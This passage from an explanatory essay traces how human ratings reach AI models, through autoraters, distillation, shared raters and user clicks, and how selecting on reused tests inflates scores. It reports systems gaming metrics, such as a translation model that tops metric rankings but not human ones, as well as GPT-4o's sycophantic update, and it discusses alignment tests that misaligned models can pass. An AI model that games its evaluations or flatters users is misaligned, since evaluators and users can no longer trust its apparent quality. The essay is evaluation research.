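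In September 2025, Google gave the Guardian a slightly broader denial for an article about the working conditions of Gemini raters. In *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, Tangermann quotes a spokesperson as saying that quality raters provide "external feedback on our products" and that their ratings help Google measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

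Taken literally, the last two words of the 2025 statement rule out using the ratings to train a reward model, because a reward model is also a model. A denial about Gemini alone would leave that possibility open, since Google could say that ratings used this way affected Gemini only indirectly. But a spokesperson answering a reporter may not choose words that carefully, and "our models" may mean only the ones Google offers to the public.

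It is also unclear which work the denial covers. One rater who worked on medical topics such as chemotherapy for bladder cancer told the Guardian she imagined a patient "googling what I'm editing". If she was rewriting answers, Google could train a model to imitate her edits while keeping scores for measurement. The workers can't resolve this. Another GlobalLogic rater said of the work, "We had no idea where it was going".

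The court's findings on rater scores concern search ranking and do not establish that Google trained Gemini on such scores. The court did examine some of Gemini's training data, but it was looking for data on clicks and searches. It found that Google does not use such data in pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Google had considered doing so but decided the benefit was too small to justify it.

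The record contains little evidence about later stages of training. Google's search team trains Gemini models further to write AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. One model involved, MAGIT, is trained on what a witness called "Search data". The plaintiffs never explained what kind of data this was, how much Google used or how much it mattered, so it may or may not include raters' scores. The court declined to order Google to share it, mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Google's advantage in search made its AI answers better than its competitors'.

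None of this is good evidence that Gemini raters' work stays out of training. The plaintiffs had no need to ask about ratings of chatbot answers, so the lack of a finding is very weak evidence either way. The only information on whether those ratings train Gemini is Google's denial, the accounts of workers who don't know, and a related case in which the word "directly" turned out to allow training.

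Search ratings may still affect what Gemini users read, even if Google never trained Gemini on them. According to the notes of the call with Nayak, RankEmbed's quality is evident in a Google product called FastSearch. The Gemini app can use FastSearch to find web pages on which to base an answer. If FastSearch relies on RankEmbed, as the notes imply, then raters' scores for web pages help determine which pages Gemini receives before it answers.

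## By which routes do ratings reach a model that was never trained on them directly?

RankEmbed shows how ratings of web pages can affect a Gemini answer even if Google never trained Gemini on them. Ratings can also reach a model through an autorater that scores its answers during training, or through training data that another model wrote. Even when a company keeps the ratings out, its model can learn the same preferences from the same raters or guidelines. Machine translation has the best public record of this because researchers publish their ratings, the autoraters they build from them and the results of training on those autoraters.

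### Through an autorater

WMT, a yearly conference on machine translation, holds a contest in which people rate the output of competing systems. Under one method, direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters score each translation from 0 to 100. Under another, called MQM, professional translators mark the errors. A minor error generally adds 1 point and a major error 5, so a lower score is better. The ratings are public, and they reach later translation models in four steps:

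1. People rate translations to find out which systems are best.
2. Researchers train an autorater on those ratings. Translation researchers call their autoraters metrics.
3. A developer trains a new translation model, using a metric's scores as rewards or to choose training examples.
4. Someone evaluates the new model with the same metric or a similar one.

Google took the second step when it built MetricX-25. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025) trained it on WMT's direct assessment scores from 2015 to 2023 and its MQM scores from 2020 to 2023, then used the 2024 ratings to pick the best saved version. People gave all these ratings to evaluate translation systems, not to train models.

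Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) documents the other two steps. TranslateGemma is a set of translation models based on Gemma 3, Google's open language model. Google had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 128 translations of each selected passage, then used an earlier version of MetricX to choose the best ones as training examples. After training on those, Google improved the model further with reinforcement learning, using rewards from five sources, including MetricX and a second metric trained on MQM ratings. The ratings therefore influenced both the choice of training examples and the rewards, although Google lists no ratings among the training examples themselves.

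The largest TranslateGemma scored 3.09 on MetricX, where lower is better, against 4.04 for the original Gemma 3, and MetricX scores improved in all 55 language pairs. Professional translators rated the output in 10 pairs and found TranslateGemma better in seven and about level in two. It did worse from Japanese to English, mainly because it mistranslated names. From English to German, the MetricX score improved by 27 percent on one set of texts, but on another set the translators gave the new model 2.3 and the old one 2.2. Training on these metrics improved translation in most of the pairs the translators rated, but the metrics also improved in some pairs where the translators found no gain.

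Google also reported better scores on COMET22, a metric it had not used as a reward, and took this as a sign that the improvement was general. That inference is weaker than it looks. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, studied what they call metric interference, which means using the same metric, or a related one, both to tune a model and to evaluate it. In one experiment they trained four copies of a small language model to translate. Each copy got 80,000 examples from the same pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. These are the results from English to Chinese:

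| Examples chosen by | CometKiwi score (higher is better) | xCOMET score (higher is better) | MetricX score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | **73.0** | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | **74.8** | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | **2.44** |

On every metric, the best score went to the copy trained on examples selected with that metric. Every filtered copy also scored higher on all three metrics than the one trained on randomly chosen examples, so filtering probably helped. But these scores don't show which filter worked best, because a different copy came first on each metric.

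The distortion was stronger when a metric chose among finished translations. Pombal and colleagues had a larger model write 20 translations of each text, then chose one using COMET, a metric from the same family as CometKiwi and xCOMET. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while a simple measure of overlap with a human translation fell from 43.2 to 39.8. By an earlier rule of thumb, people would prefer the output with a COMET gain of that size more than 90 percent of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is probably too high when COMET itself chose the output.

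A simplified calculation shows why switching to a second metric may not solve the problem. Suppose a translation's score on metric A is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts, each with a standard deviation of 1 point: its real quality, a bias that A shares with metric B, and a quirk of A alone. If a developer keeps the best of 20 translations according to A, the winner will score on average about 3.2 points above the mean on A. Only a third of that, 1.1 points, is real quality. Metric B shares the bias but not the quirk, so it shows a gain of 2.2 points, twice the real one.

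Translation metrics probably share biases, because researchers train most of them on similar data with similar designs. On data from the 2024 contest, Pombal and colleagues compared how well several metrics matched people's rankings of translation systems when one system had used COMET to choose its translations. COMET scored 0.828 on their scale of agreement. The other two leading reference-based metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, scored 0.820 and 0.822, so switching to either would not have improved agreement. Pombal and colleagues' own correction method also scored 0.828, though it did slightly better than COMET among the strongest systems.

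Some developers still train and evaluate with related metrics. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes translation models for 1,600 languages, used MetricX for half of its final reward and reported results in xCOMET. Two other papers took more care. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) also based half of its reward on a metric trained on ratings, but based the other half on whether the source and translation have the same meaning, to guard against translations that read well but are wrong. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) chose translations with one metric, evaluated them with five others, and added human raters for English to Japanese.

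### What happened at WMT in 2025

The 2025 contest showed a striking gap between metric scores and human ratings. The organizers, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), first ranked the entries automatically, as they report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. For most languages, they combined three metrics trained on human judgments, including xCOMET, with scores from two language models given a rating prompt called GEMBA. People then rated the leading entries in 16 language pairs.

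One entry was Shy-hunyuan-MT, from the Chinese technology company Tencent. As Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, explain, its reward during training was

r = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × xCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek

BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, and the last term is a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), on a closely related Tencent model, describes getting DeepSeek's scores with a prompt adapted from GEMBA. So 80 percent of the reward probably came from metrics closely related to the autoraters in the contest's automatic ranking.

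Shy came first in that ranking for every pair except English to Bhojpuri. In the human ratings, it was statistically tied for first in only two of the 15 other pairs that people rated. The table shows five of those 15. People scored the translations from 0 to 100, and the human ranks include a professional translation as one of the entries.

| Language pair | Shy's rank by metrics | Shy's rank by people | Shy's human score | Best system's human score |
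| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English to Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |

Kocmi and colleagues write that Shy's rewards "may" explain the gap. They saw similar drops for other entries, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose among translations. This is good evidence of a pattern, but isolating the cause would require a copy of Shy trained without those rewards. Metrics can also misjudge translations that nobody has tuned to them. *In the Blind* (2026) found that three metrics agreed with people on only 56 to 58 percent of pairs of WMT25 translations, when guessing would give 50. Despite the gap, Shy was the best system in 10 language pairs among entries that kept to the contest's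 restrictions.

Reusing ratings through a metric preserves level 1 separation but breaks level 2. Ratings can reach a translation model this way without anyone intending to train it on them, although someone has to choose the metric as a reward. WMT wanted to compare systems, metric developers wanted a cheaper way to do so, and Tencent wanted a reward that matched "human preferences and evaluation metrics", in the words of Zheng and colleagues.

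The newest ratings avoid this problem for a while. People rated the 2025 entries after the teams had submitted them, so the ratings were at level 4 for those entries and could reveal the gap. Now that the ratings are public, developers can train the next generation of metrics on them, so WMT (2026) needed new human ratings for its next contest.

### Through text that another model writes

Suppose a company uses raters' votes to train a reward model, and uses the reward model to train chatbot A. It then has A answer 30,000 prompts and trains chatbot B to imitate the answers. B's training data contains no votes, and no reward model scores B's output. But if the votes made A less likely to open with "What a great question!", B will probably avoid the phrase too.

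This kind of training is common. OpenAI trains its chat models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models" before reinforcement learning begins. Tencent trained Shy to imitate translations by several other models, including DeepSeek-V3, which it also used to score Shy's output. Any preferences that DeepSeek's developers had trained into DeepSeek-V3 could therefore reach Shy through both the translations and the scores.

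In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of reuse distorts scores. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each set of answers. The same three large models then acted as autoraters and compared the students' answers to new questions. If an autorater is fair, a student should do no better with the model that wrote its training data than with another autorater.

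For two models A and B, the preference leakage score is

½ × [(W_A − M_A)/M_A + (W_B − M_B)/M_B]

W_A is the win rate that A gives its own student against B's student, and M_A is the average of the win rates that A and B give A's student. W_B and M_B are defined the same way for B's student. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each give their own student a win rate of 60 percent and the other's student 40 percent. Each student averages 50 percent and gets 10 points more than that from its own teacher. Since 10 is a fifth of 50, the score is 20 percent.

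With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. A second student model showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.9, 21.9 and 1.7 percent in the same order. Every large score involves Gemini, which makes it hard to say how general the problem is. GPT-4o and Llama may still be biased despite their near-zero scores. If they favor similar answers, they may overrate each other's students as much as their own, and the score cannot detect a bias that both share.

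The distortion became weaker as the autorater became less closely related to the model that wrote the data. These are the averages for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral as the student:

| Relation between the autorater and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Different model in the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

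Much of the effect seems to come from style. In a later test, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove their distinctive style but keep the content, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The autoraters could not reliably recognize their own students' answers when asked, so their bias did not depend on explicit recognition. A simple classifier trained to identify which student wrote an answer was right 82 percent of the time.

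The method of training mattered even more. When students learned from an autorater's choices between two answers instead of imitating answers the autorater wrote, the score fell from 23.6 to 5.2 percent. The lower figure is more comparable to side-by-side ratings, which are also choices. Still, the experiment measured the spread of a model's preferences and used no human ratings, so it supports the idea that raters' taste can spread from model to model but can't show how much of it survives.

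Training a model on data written by another model breaks level 2 for any ratings used to tune that other model, because those ratings then indirectly shape the new model's training. This can happen without anyone intending or knowing it. A developer who trains on the output of another company's chatbot usually can't find out whose ratings shaped the chatbot. The developer's own evaluation ratings may still be at level 4, even though its model has picked up the preferences of other raters.

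### Through shared raters and guidelines

A model can learn the habits of particular people along with the task. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied language-understanding tests with questions written by paid workers. Models did better when they were also given the identity of each question's writer, and often did worse on questions by people who had written none of the training set. The researchers recommended that different people write the training and test questions.

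OpenAI checked for a similar problem with ratings in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It asked contractors who had supplied no training data to compare the model's answers with those of an older model, GPT-3. These contractors preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors whose ratings had trained it did. OpenAI also split its training contractors into five groups, and repeatedly trained reward models on four groups' ratings and tested them on the fifth group's. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of the choices made by contractors in the group left out of training, compared with 72.4 percent for contractors in the training groups.

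A gap of about 3 points suggests that the reward models learned mostly shared preferences rather than individual ones. But OpenAI's instructions could have shaped the preferences of both groups, since the new contractors came from the same vendors as the others and did the same kind of task.

One of TranslateGemma's rewards came from a metric trained on MQM ratings, and the translators who later evaluated the model also followed the MQM guidelines. Their ratings were new, which makes them far better evidence than another metric's scores. But the ratings were based on the same way of counting errors as the reward, so they could not show whether the model had improved in ways that MQM doesn't measure.

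A study within the WMT25 contest suggests that error counts can miss a translation's strengths. A researcher with translation experience re-rated 40 documents translated from English to Serbian, marking unusually natural, idiomatic passages as well as errors. A system from the middle of the official ranking had the highest share of idiomatic words, 5.7 percent compared with 4.2 percent for the human translation, but it also made many grammatical mistakes. One person's judgment of a small sample doesn't show that the official ranking was wrong. However, rewarding a model only for avoiding errors does little to encourage idiomatic writing.

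A company can train a model on its rating guidelines without using any ratings. The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Tencent translation model trained this way. A language model followed a written rubric to score each translation for accuracy, consistency and cultural fit, and the total served as the reward. If a company gives human raters the same rubric for the final evaluation, it has trained the model toward that evaluation before collecting any human ratings.

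Sharing raters or guidelines violates none of the four levels. It can easily happen by accident, because hiring one contractor and writing one set of guidelines is cheaper than doing both twice.

### Through users' clicks

Users also rate the quality of ChatGPT's answers when they click thumbs-up, and OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it trains its models partly with these ratings. The failed GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how they can make a model worse.

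OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, each with its own weight, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI says the new click signal and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the click signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks have 10 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins 0.76 to 0.54. If they have half, the flattering answer wins 0.70 to 0.60. The order reverses once clicks have more than 37.5 percent of the weight, even though the answers and what each signal measures stay the same.

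How much the clicks contributed is uncertain. OpenAI gave no figures for their weight and called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's account is still strong evidence that clicks shaped the model, because the company was describing its own training and had little reason to invent an embarrassing detail.

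When a company uses clicks as a reward, it deliberately trains on them, which breaks level 2 for the clicks. This also makes later tests based on users' clicks less informative, even if the company doesn't intend that. Public voting sites have the same problem when developers train on their votes. The ratings of paid raters can still be kept separate, so a company could truthfully say that its quality raters don't train its chatbot, even though millions of unpaid users do.

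### Through contractors

Contractors may carry ratings or rating habits from one project to another. Data workers do move between projects, as Ruth Fowler and one of Cox's sources did, but neither account shows that ratings collected for one client's tests ended up in another client's training data.

In the WMT25 contest, the raters for English to Italian were employees of the AI company Cohere who had experience annotating the output of language models. Two of the entries they rated were based on Cohere's own model, Command A. If the raters' usual annotations had helped train Command A, the model would have learned the preferences of the people who later judged it. Kocmi and colleagues report scores of 75.5 and 73.2 for the two entries, behind four others at about 79. Any advantage wasn't enough to win, but it would take a second group of raters from outside Cohere to show whether there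 was one.

The level of separation depends on what the contractor carries over from one project to the other. If only the raters are shared, all four levels can hold, as they can when a company shares raters internally. If the contractor reuses the ratings, it breaks level 1 or level 2, depending on what the ratings are used to train. The client that paid for the evaluation may not have intended either breach and may have no way of noticing.

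## How much does a model gain when ratings are used only to choose between versions?

When a company uses ratings only to pick the best version of a model, the winner's score is usually a few points too high because part of its lead over the other versions is luck. New ratings can show how much, but if they come from the same raters, they won't expose a lead that comes from those raters' taste. The error in the score can grow much larger if developers make many choices in sequence using the same stored data.

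### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a chatbot that are all equally good. Raters compare each version with the same older chatbot on 1,000 prompts, and in the long run every version would win 50 percent of the time. In 1,000 comparisons, one version might win 512 and another 489 by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

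√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 points.

Any single version is as likely to score too high as too low, but the winner's score tends to be too high because the company picked it for scoring well. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The best of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winner shows a win rate of about 53 percent. If the company then collects 1,000 new votes on that version, its win rate will fall back to about 50 percent.

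| Equally good versions | Winner's average luck, in standard errors | Winner's average luck, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 |

The amount luck adds to the best version's score grows slowly with the number of versions. Halving it takes four times as many votes, and getting it below 1 point with 20 versions would take about 8,700 votes per version.

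Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the error comes from chance. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated the size of this error on 14 language-model benchmarks, including two on which other models judge the quality of answers. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, they drew about 270 tasks at random, ranked 173 models on them, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. They repeated this 5,000 times and averaged the differences, then scaled the average down because smaller samples are noisier than the full test.

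The two leading models had scored 79.2 percent, of which an estimated 0.9 points was luck. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Across all 14 benchmarks, the estimated luck in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues also checked the method by ranking models on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half. Correcting for luck reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

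### How much of the lead is real

Real versions differ in quality, so picking the winner usually improves the model as well as its score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the part that is luck:

luck = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best result exceeds the average (1.87 for 20 versions), and h² is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. These are the results for 20 versions with 1,000 independent votes each:

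| Standard deviation of true win rates | Winner's measured lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1.6 points | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 points | 6.3 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

When the versions differ a lot, the company gains 5 points of real quality and overstates the result by only 1.4. But it gains almost nothing when they hardly differ, and still reports a similar success. Small differences are probably more common late in development, when most of the easy improvements are done.

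Launching every version that scores higher than the current one can let harmful changes through. Suppose a change makes the chatbot 1.6 points worse and the standard error is also 1.6 points. The change will appear to be an improvement 16 percent of the time. In those cases its score is on average 2.4 points too high, so it looks 0.8 points better than the current version. A company that runs as many side-by-side tests as Google would probably launch some harmful changes if it relied on this rule alone.

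### Similar versions share their luck

The 3-point figure assumes that each version's luck is independent of the others'. A company would probably test all 20 versions on the same prompts, and versions of one chatbot tend to give similar answers. If the prompts suit all of them, every score rises together, which doesn't help any version win. If the results have a correlation of ρ, the winner's average luck is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would cut it from 3.0 points to 1.5.

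In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), Mania, Miller and colleagues measured this similarity among 66 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a widely used benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62 percent. The difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would reduce the luck in the chatbot example to about 1.9 points.

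Models' scores probably have less random error in common when they come from human votes than when they come from image labels. Every model is graded against the same stored label for an image, but two raters can disagree about the same pair of answers, and one rater can change her mind, so even two identical chatbots would get somewhat different results.

### How little information a choice carries

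Choosing one of 20 versions reveals at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the ratings, no matter how many votes went into the choice. A set of 1,000 votes between two answers can carry up to 1,000 bits, and training on them can put much of that information into the model. Under the limit given earlier for pass/fail results, when the best of 20 versions is chosen on a test of 1,000 prompts, its score is at most 5.5 points too high, with 95 percent confidence.

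*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports the same contrast in an experiment with 36,000 small image and language models. Models trained directly on the test data memorized nearly all of it, scoring 100 percent on both image tests and at least 98.9 percent on three language tests. The researchers then used test data only to choose the best of 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. This inflated scores on every benchmark, but the effect was often small compared with other sources of random variation. In many cases, they would have chosen the same model using separate validation data.

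### Why repeated choices are worse

A company can reuse the same stored votes to check many autoraters in turn. If developers fix all k autoraters before they see any results, the error on n stored votes grows no faster than roughly √(log k / n). If they use earlier results to design the next autorater, the error can grow much faster, like √(k / n).

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how this can happen with a simple attack. Suppose a developer knows nothing about the stored votes but can submit predictions and see their scores:

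1. The developer submits k lists of random guesses.
2. She discards every list that scores below 50 percent.
3. For each comparison, she takes the guess that most of the remaining lists share.

Each remaining list agrees with the raters slightly more than half the time by luck, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 stored votes, the majority vote scores about 57 percent with 100 lists and about 64 percent with 400. Picking the single best list would give only about 54 or 55 percent. On new votes, all of these methods are right half the time.

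Honest developers can make a similar mistake. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* describes an experiment in which labels and 10,000 measured features were all random, so no method could beat 50 percent accuracy on new data. A simulated analyst selected features that seemed related to the labels in both the training data and the held-out data, a sensible precaution against features that work only in the training data. The analyst then combined 500 of the selected features and tested the combination on the same held-out data, where it scored over 63 percent.

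### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

The same paper proposes a reusable holdout, which answers developers' questions about held-out data while revealing very little about it. Applied to autoraters, it would work like this:

1. The developer has full access to a set of training votes and asks how often a new autorater agrees with the raters.
2. A program computes the rate of agreement on the training votes and on the held-out votes.
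3. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program reports the training rate. The developer learns only that the two rates are close.
4. If they differ by more, the program reports the held-out rate with some random noise and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. This hides the effect of any single held-out vote, so the developer can't learn the chance patterns in that set. In the experiment with random labels, the method kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the true accuracy.

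The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than most rating projects have. Taken literally, the theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out votes to keep all errors below 10 points with 95 percent confidence, even for 100 questions and a budget of one. The method can still work well in cases the theorem doesn't cover, as it did in the experiment, which used only 10,000 held-out examples and looser settings than the proof allows.

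Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It was designed for public leaderboards, where competitors submit predictions again and again:

1. The organizer keeps a record of the best score so far and sets a minimum step, such as 2 points.
2. If a new submission beats the record by more than the step, the organizer publishes its score, rounded to the nearest step, as the new record.
3. Otherwise, the organizer repeats the old record.

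If the step is 2 points and the record is 60 percent, a submission that scores 61.5 percent gets the answer "60", and one that scores 62.7 percent gets "62". The record can rise at most about 50 times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little. With a well-chosen step, the error grows roughly like the cube root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, so extra submissions add very little to it. A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically from the variation in the data.

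Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Ranking them with the automatic Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the changes were not statistically significant. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can allow severe overfitting when the sample is small, as it often is with human ratings.

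Both methods also stop working if developers read the held-out examples, like the engineer who read 50 badly rated answers.

### What heavily reused tests show

In practice, years of reusing test sets have done much less damage than the worst-case formulas allow. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller image benchmark, CIFAR-10, closely following the original procedures and using the same sources of photographs. Researchers had been tuning models on both benchmarks for almost a decade.

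Accuracy on the new tests was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the drop, because the models kept almost the same order, and newer models, which had had more chance to adapt to the old tests, lost less than older ones. On CIFAR-10, one early model fell from 88.5 to 77.5 percent, while the best one fell from 98.4 to 95.5. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest images.

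Kaggle contests allow a cleaner comparison because the organizers usually split one test set at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined 120 contests and found little overfitting, typically less than 1 point of accuracy even among the top submissions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

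One exception was a contest with a public test set of only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000, but they were far from independent because they were brain recordings from seven people. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics contest in which a team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth.

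Overfitting is usually mild, and there are several plausible reasons, which can all be true at once. Mania and colleagues emphasize the similarity between models and also cite evidence that overfitting is harder when a test has many possible labels. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who check only whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect using the Ladder.

### Do chatbot ratings behave the same way?

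Human ratings are safer than a fixed answer key in one respect, because a new chatbot version produces new answers, which usually need new votes. The luck in last month's votes therefore doesn't carry over, and the majority-vote attack has no fixed answer key to exploit. If the company reuses the prompts, developers can still adapt to them, but each new set of votes remains partly independent of earlier ones.

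Other differences make ratings more vulnerable. A side-by-side vote has only two main outcomes, so it lacks the protection that comes from having many labels. The votes may also come from a few raters with strong habits. As with the brain recordings from seven people, 10,000 votes from seven raters provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent votes would.

The biggest difference between human ratings and an image test is that ratings also reflect raters' tastes. Suppose all 20 versions are equally useful, but raters prefer the style of some, which gives the true win rates a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,000 votes per version, the winner scores about 54.8 percent. When similar raters cast new votes, its score falls to 52.9 percent, because new votes remove the luck in the first score but not the effect of style. The remaining 2.9 points above 50 percent reflect a real preference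 among raters but no gain in usefulness. An image test has this problem only if its labels are systematically wrong.

Search ratings are a closer comparison than photographs, though the evidence is thin. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a leaderboard that ranks search systems by human judgments of which pages are relevant. The top system on 5,793 public queries would be expected to rank third or fourth on a set of 45 private ones, depending on the measure. The drop could be mild overfitting, but with only 45 queries it could easily be chance.

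Recent evidence on language models is mixed. Fregonara and colleagues found that rankings barely changed when developers tuned all the models on the test set, but their language tasks had known correct answers and their largest model had only 142 million parameters. Comparing a model tuned on the test set with one that wasn't would still be unfair. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that benchmarks now guide the development of language models so strongly that they have lost much of their value as measurements, partly because models quickly reach top scores on new benchmarks while still having basic weaknesses. This criticism covers training data and design choices as well as selection, so it can't show how much damage selection does alone.

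None of these studies followed a chatbot through many rounds of selection by human votes and then tested it with new raters. For a single choice among similar versions, with 1,000 votes per version, a reasonable estimate of the error is 1 to 3 points. After hundreds of choices based on the same raters' votes, the error from luck may still be small, but the error from those raters' particular tastes could be much larger.

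### Is rejecting bad versions different from training against a test?

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which rejecting models that failed a test raised the chance of getting an aligned one from 10 to 50 percent. Training models to pass the test left that chance near 10 percent.

The difference depends on how easily a bad model can become one that passes. The post compares two people who want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers on the street to translate a sentence into French, and the first who can probably speaks the language. Bob uses the same test but announces the sentence and the prize on a poster, which gives people who speak no French a reason and a chance to look up the translation.

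If raters favor a confident tone, using their votes to choose among 20 versions of a chatbot can at most select the one that sounds most confident, whereas training on those votes can make the chatbot sound more confident than any of the 20.

According to the post, a weak test offers little protection. If 1 percent of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes still has only about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Combining several independent tests could offer more protection.

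A reader objected that the training ideas may all succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is fairly easy, so that 20 percent of ideas work, or very hard, so that none do. On average, 10 percent of ideas still work, but a developer who keeps trying until a model passes the test will eventually get a passing model even in the hard case. With the same 90 percent accurate test, that model is aligned 69 percent of the time in the easy case and never in the hard one. The average is 35 percent, compared with 50 percent if each idea succeeded or failed independently.

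*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that each failure is evidence that the ideas behind the model are bad. About one model in four passes in the easy case, and one in ten in the hard case. A developer who gets eight failures in a row should worry more about the ninth model, even if it passes. The post recommends using good tests on trial runs to learn which ideas work, instead of only filtering the final models.

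Its main argument is that training on a test can sometimes be the better choice. The odds that a model is aligned after passing are

odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned model passes).

In the original example, the odds that a model that passes the test is aligned are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a probability of 50 percent. If training on the test makes it much less informative, so that the ratio falls from 9 to 1.5, but also makes half of all models aligned, the odds are 1 × 1.5, or 60 percent. If training makes only a quarter of models aligned, the odds are 1/3 × 1.5, or 33 percent, and it would have been better to use the test only to reject models that fail.

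The same calculation applies to ratings if we replace "aligned" with "useful". Training a chatbot on votes can make it much more useful while making later votes a worse test of its usefulness.

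## What happened on Arena, where public votes are both test and training data?

Arena, the best-known public chatbot ranking, is based on visitors' votes, and it shares votes and prompts with the companies that build the chatbots. Developers can openly train on the same data that is used to test their models, so Arena shows what happens when nobody tries to keep the two uses apart. Training on Arena data probably raises a model's score there, but there is little evidence on how much it improves the model's answers for people who use it elsewhere.

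### How a vote becomes a ranking and training data

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then Arena in January 2026. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. Arena calls each comparison a battle. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes.

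Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that reward models use to predict raters' choices. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by d points should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64 percent, and a lead of 10 points means 51 percent.

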